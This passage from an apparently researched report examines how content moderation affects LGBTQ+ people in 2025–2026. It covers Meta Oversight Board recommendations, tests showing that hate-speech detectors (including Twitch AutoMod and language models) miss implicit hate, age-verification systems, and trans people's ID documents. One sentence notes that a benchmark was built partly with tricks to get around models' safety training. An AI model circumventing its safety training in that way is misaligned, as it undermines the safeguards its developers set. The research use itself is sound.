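2. It should remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy, because the word suggests that being trans is an ideology.
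3. It should let users name trusted accounts that can report bullying for them.
4. When it groups several reports about one post, it should keep the one most likely to come from the person targeted.

The last addresses a flaw that the Polish case exposed. If Meta's software had kept a stranger's report of the toilet video and closed the trans woman's own report as a duplicate, hers might never have counted.

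The Board later gave an opinion on Community Notes, the user-written notes that replaced professional fact-checkers in the US as part of the January 2025 announcement. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says that this opinion, which doesn't reconsider the rules on hate, will guide the introduction of the notes in other countries.

The Board had suggested replacing the wording on "transgenderism" with "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation", which would not have changed what users may post. Meta replied in 2025 that it would consider ways to update its terminology. In March 2026, nearly a year after the ruling, it reported that it was still "assessing feasibility".

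## 2025–2026: Hate against queer people that detectors miss

Even where a platform's rules still ban an attack on queer people, its software may miss it. In several tests published in 2025 and 2026, detectors missed far more implicit hate than explicit hate. It is less clear whether detectors protect LGBTQ+ people worse than other groups, and almost none of the tests counted attacks on non-binary people separately.

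### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues' audit tested five moderation APIs on four collections of text. ToxiGen contains mostly subtle sentences written by a language model. SBIC (the Social Bias Inference Corpus) contains real social media posts, many of which rely on stereotypes. HateXplain's short posts and Civil Comments' longer ones contain blunter hate. About half the texts in each collection were hateful. Each cell below gives the share of harmless texts a service wrongly flagged, then the share of hateful texts it missed.

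| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 44% / 20% | 8% / 8% |
| Google | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 77% / 4% | 58% / 2% |
| Microsoft | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 61% / 10% | 20% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 6% / 33% | 9% / 53% | 41% / 9% | 17% / 26% |
| Perspective | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 42% / 21% | 3% / 21% |

OpenAI's published 33% miss rate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Combined with its false-positive rate, it would give an accuracy of about 81% on a balanced dataset, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. A miss rate of about 54% would match that accuracy.

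If OpenAI's corrected figure is right, every service missed more than a third of the hateful text in ToxiGen. Google missed the least hate in three of the four collections, but only because it flagged so much text overall. On HateXplain, it flagged 96% of the hateful posts and 77% of the harmless ones.

In their abstract, Hartmann and colleagues write that the services miss implicit hate "especially" when it targets LGBTQIA+ people. This claim is hard to confirm because they publish miss rates only for all groups combined. When they describe results by group, they report that hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people most often escaped detection.

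For each group, they do publish how often a random hateful text outscored a random harmless one, where 50% is no better than chance. To make groups comparable, the team mixed each group's texts with an equal number drawn at random from the whole collection. These are the scores for LGBTQIA+ text:

| Service | ToxiGen | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 69% | 90% | 85% |
| Google | 57% | 83% | 60% |
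| Microsoft | 49% | 75% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 86% | 95% | 72% |
| Perspective | 73% | 89% | 86% |
| Average, LGBTQIA+ | 67% | 86% | 73% |
| Average, women | 81% | 81% | 80% |

Across the five services, LGBTQIA+ text had the lowest average score of all eight groups on both ToxiGen and Civil Comments, but the highest of the six groups with results on HateXplain. The services could therefore recognise anti-gay hate when it looked like HateXplain's short, crude posts, but did badly on ToxiGen's subtler sentences, for which Microsoft's scores were useless.

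This does not show that the services miss more hate against LGBTQ+ people. A service can also score low because it overestimates how hateful harmless texts about gay people are, and Hartmann and colleagues found many such cases. The ToxiGen scores are also based on only 480 LGBTQIA+ sentences, half of them hateful.

### What one word adds

The audit also found that "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" received a higher average hate score across the five services (0.31) than "Being straight is fun" (0.25).

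Hartmann and colleagues made such comparisons for 34 identity words, 12 of them for LGBTQ+ people. The average gap was 0.05 for the label "LGBTQ+" but 0.24 for "gay". A gap of 0.24 could raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.5 to 0.74, past a threshold of 0.7. The gaps were generally smaller in hateful sentences, because the rest of the sentence had already pushed the score close to its maximum. The score added for "gay" therefore causes many wrongful flags while doing little to help a service catch hate.

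Two of the researchers also read a sample of the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain and sorted them by cause. Of the 1,086 misses, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, depending on the service. Another 8% to 15% used an unfamiliar or indirect name for the target group, and 4% to 9% contained positive words that seem to have hidden the insult.

They also sorted 928 wrongful flags. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of these. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's wrongful flags, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. These percentages are shares of each service's mistakes and depend on how many reclaimed slurs the two collections contain, so Perspective's zero doesn't contradict its poor results on reclaimed slurs in HateCheck.

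### Twitch's chat filter

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested a complete moderation tool in use, Twitch's AutoMod. Twitch is a live video site where viewers type messages into a public chat. AutoMod holds suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers can choose how strict it is for each kind of abuse.

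The team opened Twitch streams that nobody else could watch and used automated accounts to post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, including ToxiGen and SBIC. Twitch kept banning the accounts, so the researchers had to create 30.

With its discrimination filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly held about 16% of the harmless ones. It caught 41% of the hate in a collection that trained writers wrote to fool classifiers, 19% in SBIC, and only 6% to 7% in two collections of implicit hate.

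Shukla and colleagues then took 110 offensive but slur-free messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod caught all 110.

AutoMod shows the same weakness with messages about LGBTQ+ people. It held "All LGBTQ people should live freely" and gave "Sexuality, sex, or gender" as the reason, but let through a message proposing a separate class for trans students so that they would "not gross me out". In a wider test, the team asked GPT-4o to write educational or empowering statements using 20 sensitive words and phrases. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod held 89.5% of the statements on a moderate setting and 98.5% on the strictest. Twenty phrases are too few to estimate how often this happens to real viewers, but the rates are so high that a larger test would be unlikely to reverse the result.

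The filters did not miss hate against LGBTQ+ people unusually often. The filter for sexuality, sex and gender caught 17.5% of the hate in its category, compared with 19.0% for the misogyny filter, 12.3% for the filter for race, ethnicity and religion, and 10.6% for the disability filter.

Twitch also seems to delete some messages before they reach AutoMod, probably with a list of banned words. Shukla and colleagues report that share as 54.8% for sexuality, sex and gender and 1.5% for misogyny, but don't make clear whether it is a share of all the hateful messages or only of those Twitch stopped. The second reading is more likely, because the figure is 44% even for ToxiGen, where few sentences contain slurs and Twitch stopped very little. The first would also mean that Twitch stopped far more anti-LGBTQ+ hate than the 17.5% suggests. On either reading, Twitch relies on a word list much more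 for anti-LGBTQ+ hate than for misogyny.

The team also concluded that AutoMod ignores the surrounding conversation, because it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages when they alternated with harmless ones. That test is weak because the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so even software that read the whole chat would have had no reason to change its decisions.

Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven freely available language models, which caught 72% to 86% of the hate in a comparison where AutoMod caught 24%. But live chat must be moderated almost instantly, and a large language model may be too slow or expensive to check every message.

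### Language models on real comments

*Leveraging Large Language Models in Detecting Anti-LGBTQIA+ User-generated Texts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 4,299 comments from YouTube, Reddit and X, of which 1,256 were labelled as anti-LGBTQIA+. The researchers told each model to act as a moderator and label every comment, without giving it any examples.

They did not publish a separate miss rate, but their other figures imply one:

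| Model | Comments labelled correctly | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Hateful comments missed (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.6% | 16.0% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 86.3% | 16.8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.8% | 20.8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 24.2% | 3% |
| o1-mini | 76.9% | 28.3% | 10% |

(The paper describes its rates as averages over both labels. The published precision figures fit only if the rate of wrongful flags is the ordinary one, so the last column assumes that.)

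These models missed little of the hate but wrongly flagged many harmless comments, the opposite of AutoMod's record. They missed little partly because most of the hateful comments were easy to spot. One anti-gay slur, in its singular, plural and shortened forms, appears nearly 700 times in the 1,256 comments. The result offers little evidence about implicit hate, but it does count against the idea that software generally fails to notice abuse of queer people. Nguyen and colleagues put all such abuse under one label, so their figures can't show whether the models did worse on attacks against trans or non-binary people.

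### The same sentence about seven groups

A detector can seem to protect one group worse than another only because the test sentences about that group are harder. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this by using the 421 HateCheck templates (325 hateful, 96 harmless) that are identical for all seven of HateCheck's groups. In September 2026 they gave the sentences to four language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

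They calculated an excess error for each group:

Excess error of group *g* = average over all templates of (error on *g* − average error on the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Suppose a model misses "I really can't stand women like you" but catches the same sentence about each of the other six groups. This template adds 1 to the sum for women and subtracts one-sixth from the sum for each other group. If this happened with 27 of the 325 hateful templates and the model made no other mistakes, the excess for women would be 27 ÷ 325, or 8.3 percentage points.

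That was the actual figure for Hy4, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 11.2. DeepSeek's excess for women was 4.4 points, and GLM's was 1.6. MiniMax's was 0.6, which could be chance. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants, by 2.9 points. None of the four models showed a reliable excess of missed hate against trans and gay people. There could still be a difference of about a point, but a large one would probably have shown up.

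Overall, all four models averaged more than 95% accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences. A company that looked only at that average would not notice the gap for women.

The models also output a short reason for each answer, and Wang and Song compared the reasons within each template. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike without dehumanisation or calls for violence. It classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech based on gender identity. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, it treated that version as personal and another group's version as an attack on a protected group. The reasons follow a consistent pattern, though they may not describe how the model reached its answers.

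Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions did not close the gap, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women was still 6.7 points. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't mention immigration status and Hy4 applied it literally. YouTube dropped gender identity from its list of protected characteristics in 2025. If a platform puts such a list into a model's instructions, the model may miss attacks on trans people that it would otherwise catch, though Wang and Song didn't test this.

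GLM wrongly flagged 13 of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people (10.4%) and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On sentence templates shared across groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points. Wrongful flags on sentences about gay people also came largely from reclaimed slurs and from words that look like slurs but mean something else. A platform could therefore remove most of this disparity by handling reclaimed slurs better, without changing how its software treats ordinary mentions of gay people.

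HateCheck has been public since 2020, so these models may have seen its sentences in training, which would make their scores too high. Most of its sentences are blunt, so it also can't show how well the models detect implicit hate against trans people.

### Different systems, different answers

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, the Perspective API, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They tested more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups, built from every combination of a fixed set of parts. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different hate scores, and the gaps were especially large for some groups.

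A post that one site removes may therefore stay up on another, even if both sites have the same rule. The disagreement also makes "detectors miss hate against queer people" too broad a claim, because it can be true of one system and false of another, as the difference between AutoMod and GPT-4o suggests. But when two systems disagree, we can't tell from that alone whether one is missing hate or the other is flagging harmless text.

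### Thirty-four groups, including non-binary people

Shen and colleagues built HateBench (2025) by asking six language models to say something positive, negative or neutral about each of 34 groups, sometimes using tricks to get around the models' safety training. People then labelled the answers as hateful or harmless. The groups include non-binary people as a separate category, along with trans men, trans women, and gay, lesbian and bisexual people. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study to see whether its results held up.

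Their results by group were mostly similar to the original ones, except that nearly every detector now did badly on text about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts but also flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 15% of its flags were right. One of the wrongly flagged texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight."

Becker and colleagues attribute the problem to the thresholds they chose. They set each detector's threshold to maximize its F1 score across all groups combined, and the problem disappeared when they reran the analysis on the original study's results. Their explanation is plausible because a threshold that suits most groups can be too low for text containing "gay" if the word itself raises the score.

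The counts look wrong, though. Six models answered six prompts nine times each, which gives at most 324 texts per group, so Perspective can't have flagged 595. The researchers may have counted some texts more than once or included texts about other groups, which could also explain part of the anomaly. The result agrees with other evidence that Perspective over-flags the word "gay", but the counts of 87 and 508 shouldn't be used as an error rate.

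The replication adds evidence that text about non-binary people is hard to label. The team used GPT-5 mini to label new texts, after first checking it against the human labels in the original collection. Its F1 score for detecting hate was 0.865 overall but 0.771 for text about non-binary people, compared with 0.915 for men and 0.959 for Christians. Only text about Asian people (0.754) and Black people (0.761) had lower scores.

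A low F1 score can reflect wrongful flags as well as missed hate. Across the whole collection, GPT-5 mini labeled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. If its mistakes on non-binary people followed the same pattern, most were wrongful flags. Becker and colleagues also use F1 scores to report detector performance for each group, so their results have the same ambiguity.

### Do detectors miss more hate against non-binary people?

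Most of these tests can't answer the question, because they leave non-binary people out or combine them with other groups.

| Test | Are non-binary people a separate target? |
|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | No. None of their 12 LGBTQ+ words means non-binary |
| Wang and Song | No. HateCheck has no such group |
| Shukla and colleagues | No. One filter covers sexuality, sex and gender |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No. One label covers all anti-LGBTQIA+ comments |
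| Becker and colleagues | Yes, but the scores combine both kinds of error |

Detectors may miss attacks on non-binary people because they depend heavily on familiar words, such as slurs and group names, which these attacks often don't use. For example, a commenter can write "there are only two genders, pick one" under someone's photo. Nguyen and colleagues found the phrase "two genders" four times in the comments that DeepSeek-V3 misjudged, though they don't say whether it had missed hate or flagged harmless remarks. Some platforms' rules allow many such comments anyway.

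New words may cause a related problem. In Hartmann and colleagues' paired sentences, words for Latino people tended to score lower than words for white people. The researchers suspect that the services were trained on too few hateful examples about Latino people. "Non-binary" and the insults aimed at non-binary people are probably rare in older training data too, so detectors would miss more hate and wrongly flag fewer posts than they do for "gay". The researchers in these studies did not test this inference from one group to another.

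However, the four newer language models that Wang and Song tested caught hate against trans people about as reliably as hate against most other groups when the sentence named the group. A model that recognises an attack on "trans people" as an attack on gender identity would probably do the same for "non-binary people". Any extra misses are therefore more likely to involve indirect attacks, or platforms that use older, simpler filters.

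Even a good test with a non-binary group would not measure a platform's miss rate. Live posts come with pictures, replies and in-jokes, like the Polish post about curtains, while a test sentence stands alone. People also change their wording to get past filters. When Shukla and colleagues altered the spelling or spacing of 50 offensive phrases, AutoMod's catch rate fell from 100% to as little as 4% for some kinds of change. These differences would make a platform's real miss rate higher than the test suggests. But users can report posts that the software missed, and a platform can look at the author's profile and past violations, which would lower the rate.

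It is therefore plausible that detectors miss more hate against non-binary people, but these studies don't measure it. Hartmann and colleagues took their short paired sentences from Jigsaw's 2017 templates, which include "nonbinary", but left it out of their 34 words. Adding it would be easy and would show how each service scores the word. Measuring missed hate would take more work, because researchers would need several hundred real posts attacking non-binary people, many of which don't contain the word, and labels from people who recognise the insults.

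## 2025–2026: Age checks and identity documents

Tests of age-checking software usually report results for men and women but not for trans or non-binary people, much the same gap as in the tests of hate detectors. The gap matters more now that age laws have brought identity checks to ordinary users. Under its real-name rule, Facebook mostly asked for documents after someone had reported a name, but an age check can apply to everyone who opens an app.

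### What the laws require

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms that host pornography, or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective age assurance" to keep children from seeing it. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In the US, about half the states restrict access to pornography by age, according to Ars Technica's *The UK will scan asylum-seekers' faces for age checks* (2026), and some states also have age laws for social media. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to keep out people under 16. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines under the Digital Services Act recommend age verification for pornography and gambling sites.

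The checks affect much more than pornography. *Age Verification Is Locking Trans People Out of the Internet* (Kayyali and Mithani, 2025) quotes Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a UK campaign organisation, as saying that Reddit had restricted forums about health and advice. A BBC investigation found Reddit and X blocking posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. ABC News reported in *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) that Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox were stepping up efforts to identify children's accounts.

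### A face first, then a document

Ofcom, the UK regulator, lets platforms choose how to check users' ages. The methods it accepts include facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a photo of their face without identifying them. The software turns the photo into numbers, and a model trained on faces of known ages turns those numbers into an estimate. Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans have used this method.

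Because the estimates are rough, platforms add a margin. A site that must keep out under-18s commonly sets a "challenge age" of 25 and lets people in without further checks only if the software estimates that they are at least 25. Everyone else must prove their age in another way. Yoti, a British company that has carried out more than a billion age checks, calls this process a "waterfall".

The next step is often a document check, in which software reads the birth date on a passport or driving licence and compares the photo with a selfie. A company may also look at the sex marker or compare the name with the one on the account.

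Suppose Maya, a 28-year-old trans woman in Manchester, wants to read a Reddit forum about recovering from surgery. The age-check software estimates that she is 24, so the site asks for an identity document. Her only photo ID is a driving licence she got at 20, before she transitioned, which shows her old name and photo.

| Step | How it can fail | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate her age from a selfie | The software guesses four years too low | Another way to prove her age |
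| Read the birth date on the licence | It should pass, since the date shows she is 28 | Nothing |
| Compare the name with her account | The licence shows her old name | Skip this comparison, or accept proof of a name change |
| Compare the selfie with the licence photo | Her face has changed since she was 20 | Review by a trained person, with newer evidence |
| Compare the sex marker with her appearance | The document still records her as male | Skip this comparison |

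A site needs only the birth date to check whether a user meets the legal minimum age, so it could stop comparing name and sex without letting in more children who use their own documents. The face match is harder to drop because it stops a 15-year-old from using an older brother's licence. But a reviewer may think Maya borrowed her licence from a brother.

For an appeal to be useful, Maya would need to know which comparison failed. She would also need a reviewer who can overrule the software and who accepts evidence such as a deed poll (a UK document recording a change of name) alongside a recent photo. The trusted referees in NIST's identity guidelines do this kind of work for US federal services. Even if Maya wins, she has to tell a stranger that she is trans. The UK's data protection regulator has warned that age estimation risks being unfair if users can't challenge the result. When Kayyali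 and Mithani asked Yoti about appeals, they found instructions on its support pages to send complaints by email, and a spokesperson mentioned no other route.

### How much the margin matters

Yoti's *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) gives an average error of 2.5 years for women aged 18 to 30, which allows a rough estimate of how often women of Maya's age get sent to a document check. If errors at 28 are about that size and follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the software will place 17% of 28-year-old women under 25. The table also shows the effect of a hypothetical bias in which the software guesses two years too low, on average, for some group of women. The last column is Yoti's own figure for how many teenagers get through.

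| Challenge age | 28-year-old women sent on, no lean | Sent on, two-year lean | 13- to 17-year-olds let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 17% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 28 | 50% | 74% | 0.0% |

Lowering the challenge age from 25 to 21 would spare most of these women a document check, but it would let in seven times as many teenagers. Their share would still be small, at 0.7%, but a regulator worried about pornography may find it unacceptable. Yoti suggests a margin of three to five years for highly regulated sites, which means a challenge age of 21 to 23 for an over-18 check.

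Modest disadvantages at each step can combine into a large one. Suppose 17% of women fail the age estimate and 15% of those then fail the document check, which is close to the rejection rates Fatima and colleagues measured for several commercial systems. About 3% of women would be locked out. If 37% of trans women failed the first step and 40% of those failed the second, about 15% would be locked out. Nobody has measured the rates for trans women, so this example only illustrates how the two steps combine.

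The first error might count against Maya a second time. Yoti checks whether a document is genuine partly by comparing the age on it with the age estimated from the selfie. Yoti doesn't say how large a gap would raise suspicion, and four years may well be too small.

### Why hormones might change the estimate

Os Keyes, who had previously studied automatic gender recognition, told Kayyali and Mithani in December 2025 that no research had specifically examined how well age verification works on trans people, but thought there were "very good technical reasons to believe that such biases exist".

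Age estimators can misjudge trans adults as younger than they are, partly because hormone therapy changes the soft tissue of the face, which estimators tend to rely on. According to Keyes, feminising therapy can make trans women look younger, and masculinising therapy can in practice do the same for trans men. Both effects would push adults' estimated ages below the challenge age.

Keyes also said that age-checking systems build on older software that often treats gender as a factor. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that feeds gender features into its age estimate and another that estimates age and gender together. If a model like that misreads a trans woman as a man, it may apply what it has learned about men's ageing to her face, and its estimate could be too high or too low. Not every commercial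 product uses gender.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is, or even that it exists. People start estrogen at different ages, and it takes time to change a face, so the software's result may be no different for someone who started last month.

### What the accuracy tests record

The largest independent tests come from NIST. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran age-estimation software on about 11 million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. By August 2025 they had published results for 33 prototypes. When the software passed anyone it estimated to be 25 or older, 30 of the 33 let through a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys the same age in the immigration-office photos.

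| Test | Women or girls | Men or boys |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: 14- to 17-year-olds that Yoti's newest model put at 25 or over | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Yoti: 13- to 17-year-olds correctly put under 21 | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Yoti: average error, ages 18 to 24 | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Yoti: average error, ages 25 to 70 | 2.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Athar and colleagues: average error, all ages | 3.10 years | 2.79 years |

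Yoti attributes the difference between its results and NIST's to the photos. Yoti trained its model mainly on close-up phone selfies, while NIST used smaller images, many from office cameras. This explanation is reasonable, since NIST's own results vary a lot with image quality. A site with poor images therefore needs a higher challenge age to keep out the same share of teenagers, and will ask more adults for documents as a result.

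Yoti says its software shows "no discernible bias" by gender or skin tone. It bases that claim on the shares of 13- to 17-year-olds that the software correctly placed under 21. Those figures show whether children get in, which is what a regulator wants to know. They don't measure Maya's problem, which is that the software can mistake an adult for someone too young.

Hanaoka and colleagues do measure that error, which they call "inconvenience". With a challenge age of 25, the prototypes sent between 3.6% and 14.4% of adults aged 18 to 71 to a second check, counting each year of age equally. Yoti's newest model sent 9.2%. Even software that estimated every age correctly would send about 13%, because seven of those 54 ages are below 25. The average therefore mostly reflects how the software treats young adults, and it doesn't show the risk for someone aged 28. The published table also combines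 both sexes.

The rule's challenge age of 25 is meant to send every 18- to 24-year-old to a second check. A 20-year-old trans man therefore has to produce a document even if the software has no bias, and his problem is whether his papers match him. Bias in the estimate matters most for people a few years older.

Taking another selfie may not help. The artist Noah Kalina has taken a photo of himself every day since 2000, and NIST tested the prototypes on 1,991 of the photos. The estimates varied from day to day, typically by two years or more, so a second selfie sometimes gives a different answer. But nearly all the estimates were too high, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. If software similarly tends to underestimate Maya's age, more selfies will produce more low estimates.

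#### Research since Keyes's statement

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have filled the gap that Keyes described. Athar and colleagues came closest, because India's national identity scheme records transgender as a category. Their test set covered 97,199 men, 94,871 women and 26 transgender people. They don't report an error rate for the 26. If the errors were as large as in the rest of the test, the average for so few people could be off by about 1.4 years either way, which might hide the effect in question.

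More generally, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the assurance that age estimation gives as low to medium and lists bias as a risk. The *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), examined the shortage of data for training and testing these tools. According to POST, the study concluded that a lack of high-quality, representative photos is the main barrier to better accuracy and fairness, and that the market is unlikely to fix this alone.

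A government trial in Australia shows why it matters to measure the accuracy of age checks by group. The Age Assurance Technology Trial evaluated demographic fairness as well as accuracy. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reported that The Guardian had analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. Some adults from these groups were more likely to be classed as underage. Journalists could find this because the trial had recorded people's backgrounds.

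Testing age-estimation software on trans people wouldn't require a large study. If errors vary as much as Yoti's figures suggest, about 150 trans women and 150 other women of the same ages would be enough to detect an average difference of one year, four times out of five. The researchers should report whether the errors run high or low, because an average error that ignores direction can be the same for two groups even if the software guesses too old for one and too young for the other. Recruiting volunteers would be harder, since many trans people have good reasons not to give researchers a photo of their face linked to their gender history.

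### Papers that don't match

The document step relies on government-issued documents, and some of these have become harder to change in the US. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing that passports and other federal identity documents reflect a person's sex "at conception". The State Department stopped letting people update the sex on their passports. It sent some applicants new passports showing the sex recorded at birth, according to the ACLU's *Orr v. Trump* case page.

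Seven trans and non-binary people sued, and a federal judge blocked the passport policy in June 2025. On 6 November the Supreme Court let it take effect while the case continues. In *Trump v. Orr* (2025), the majority reasoned that sex at birth is a historical fact, like country of birth, and that printing it treats nobody differently. The vote was 6–3, according to OPB's *Supreme Court allows Trump to prohibit gender election on passports* (2025). A commentary on SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the court, objected that the order ignored the trial judge's finding that mismatched passports expose trans people to more violence, harassment and discrimination. The case is back in the trial court, where the two sides will exchange evidence until at least spring 2027.

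The U.S. State Department now issues passports only with the holder's sex at birth, and no longer grants an X marker. Older passports remain valid until they expire, their holders replace them or the department invalidates them, so the policy affects people gradually.

A passport with the "wrong" sex marker still has a correct birth date and can have a recent photo, so it should pass an age check that ignores sex. The passport policy would cause an online rejection only if a company used the marker or a reviewer noticed it and became suspicious.

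Kansas went further than the federal government by cancelling documents people already had. Hanna (2026), in *2 trans men sue Kansas over a law invalidating their driver's licenses*, put the number at about 1,700, not counting those of the two men suing. The law requires a licence to show the holder's sex at birth. Kaminski (2026), in *One Kansan gets her driver's license back*, describes the case of Jamie Miller, whose licence had shown her gender since 2017. The state wrote to her on 24 February that her licence would become invalid in two days. It then allowed a grace period, but told her in April that it had invalidated the licence because she hadn't changed it.

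In August, Judge James McCabria restored Miller's licence because the state had given her confusing notices and no real chance to be heard. His decision covered only her and did not address which sex the licence should show. He scheduled a trial of the law for late September. An age-check company that only reads the card might accept a cancelled Kansas licence, while one that checks its validity with the state could reject it, even though the birth date hasn't changed.

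#### How many people lack matching ID

The survey figures differ widely because the surveys asked about different things.

| Figure | Who it covers | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | US trans adults | Any government ID matching both name and gender |
| 43% | US trans people, in an estimate for the 2022 elections | ID that accurately shows their name and gender |
| 24% | Trans people in a 2021 UK study | Usable photo ID |
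| 19% | Non-binary people in the same study | Usable photo ID |
| 3% | Non-trans people in the same study | Usable photo ID |

The first figure comes from *Identity Documents & Transgender People* (2025), by the Movement Advancement Project (MAP), a US think tank. The figure seems to date from a 2015 survey, so it may now be too high for people who changed their documents before the recent restrictions. The others come from Stokoe and Colliver's *Trans*, people's perceptions of political participation* (2025), a study of Britain's requirement to show photo ID at polling stations.

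None of these percentages measures the share of trans people who would fail an age check. The 68% includes people whose passports have the right name and photo but the wrong sex marker, and they could still pass. The UK comparison is more relevant, because people with no usable photo ID have nothing to show if the facial age estimate fails.

People may also refuse to use the documents they have. Stokoe and Colliver surveyed 205 trans and non-binary people and interviewed 15. Most had ID that the law accepted, but some didn't want to show it because it misrepresented them or they expected a confrontation. One in four said the new voter ID rule made them less likely to vote. The participants were volunteers, and showing a card to a polling clerk differs from uploading it, but an age check could put people off for similar reasons. A company that counts only failed checks would miss people who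 left without completing one.

Updating documents isn't always realistic. According to MAP, 35% of trans and non-binary Americans who hadn't changed their legal name said cost was the main reason. People may also need one corrected document to get another. In March 2025, MAP counted eight states that didn't allow any change to the sex on a birth certificate.

Lack of ID affects other groups as well as trans people. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that Britain's planned social media ban could at first shut out more than 100,000 people aged 16 and 17. They would be old enough to have accounts but have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

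### The case for checking

Supporters of age checks point to harms to children, such as contact from sexual predators and posts encouraging eating disorders and suicide. A box that says "I am over 18" stops almost no one younger than that. Checks can also keep adults out of spaces meant for teenagers. Yubo, a social app for young people, uses Yoti's age estimates to find profiles whose stated age looks doubtful and sends them to its moderators. LGBTQ+ teenagers looking for friends online have as much reason as anyone to want this protection.

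Face estimation also has an advantage for trans adults. A 45-year-old trans woman whose documents all show her old name can pass an age check with a selfie, without revealing that name. With a documents-only rule, she would have to show it every time. Removing face estimation because it may be biased could leave many trans users worse off, unless the site offers something better than a document.

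Yoti responds to complaints about errors by saying that platforms should offer several methods, and a spokesperson told Kayyali and Mithani that it encourages customers to do so. The company describes wrongly turning away an adult as "inconvenient and annoying", but not a breach of the law. Letting a child in may break the law, which gives platforms a strong reason to err on the side of keeping people out. Wrongly excluding people may also carry legal risk in the UK, where POST notes that the Equality Act 2010 may apply if the software works less well for certain groups.

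Critics object to the checks themselves. In *When No ID Means No Internet* (EFF, 2026), York and Lalwani reject the usual description of age checks as a small loss of privacy in return for safer children, and focus on access to information. *Documentation, Verification, & Surveillance*, which Gardner wrote for the advocacy group LGBT Tech, warns that companies may keep identity data and use it for other purposes. Kayyali and Mithani add that nobody had yet shown a dramatic fall in the number of minors viewing pornography. Traffic to sites that ignored the laws was rising, and more people were using VPNs, which hide a user's location.

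In September 2026, Masnick reported in *age assurance*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, that hackers had gained access to 153 million scans of driving licences from a verification company. A leaked licence puts most people at risk of fraud, and for Maya it could also connect her old name and photo to her current life.

### Proving age without a name

The simplest safeguard is to delete the selfie. Yoti says it does so as soon as it has an age estimate, and it has a smaller model that can run on a phone or a shop's checkout without sending the image anywhere. Software that only estimates age is also poor at recognising people. In tests by *Position* (2026), age estimators set to wrongly match 1% of pairs of strangers failed to match two photos of the same person between 27% and 95% of the time. The 27% came from a commercial product, which still matched nearly three out of four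 pairs. At the much stricter setting that regulators use, the models missed 64% to 99%. The larger privacy risk is therefore that a company keeps the photo, which other software could use to identify the person.

In a second approach, a trusted issuer checks a person's document once and gives them a digital credential that confirms only that they are over 18. Websites see this confirmation but not the person's name, photo or sex marker. The European Commission released a prototype app for this in July 2025. A bank or mobile phone company could also act as the issuer.

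With this, Maya would have her documents checked once instead of on every new site, possibly in person by someone who could look at her deed poll and her face. It would also keep her old name off the servers of Reddit and its contractors. But she would still have to satisfy the issuer. A trans teenager who has just turned 18, has no passport and can't ask their parents for a birth certificate would get no credential unless the issuer accepted other proof, such as a school record or a doctor's statement.

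## 2025–2026: Suspended LGBTQ+ accounts on Instagram and Facebook

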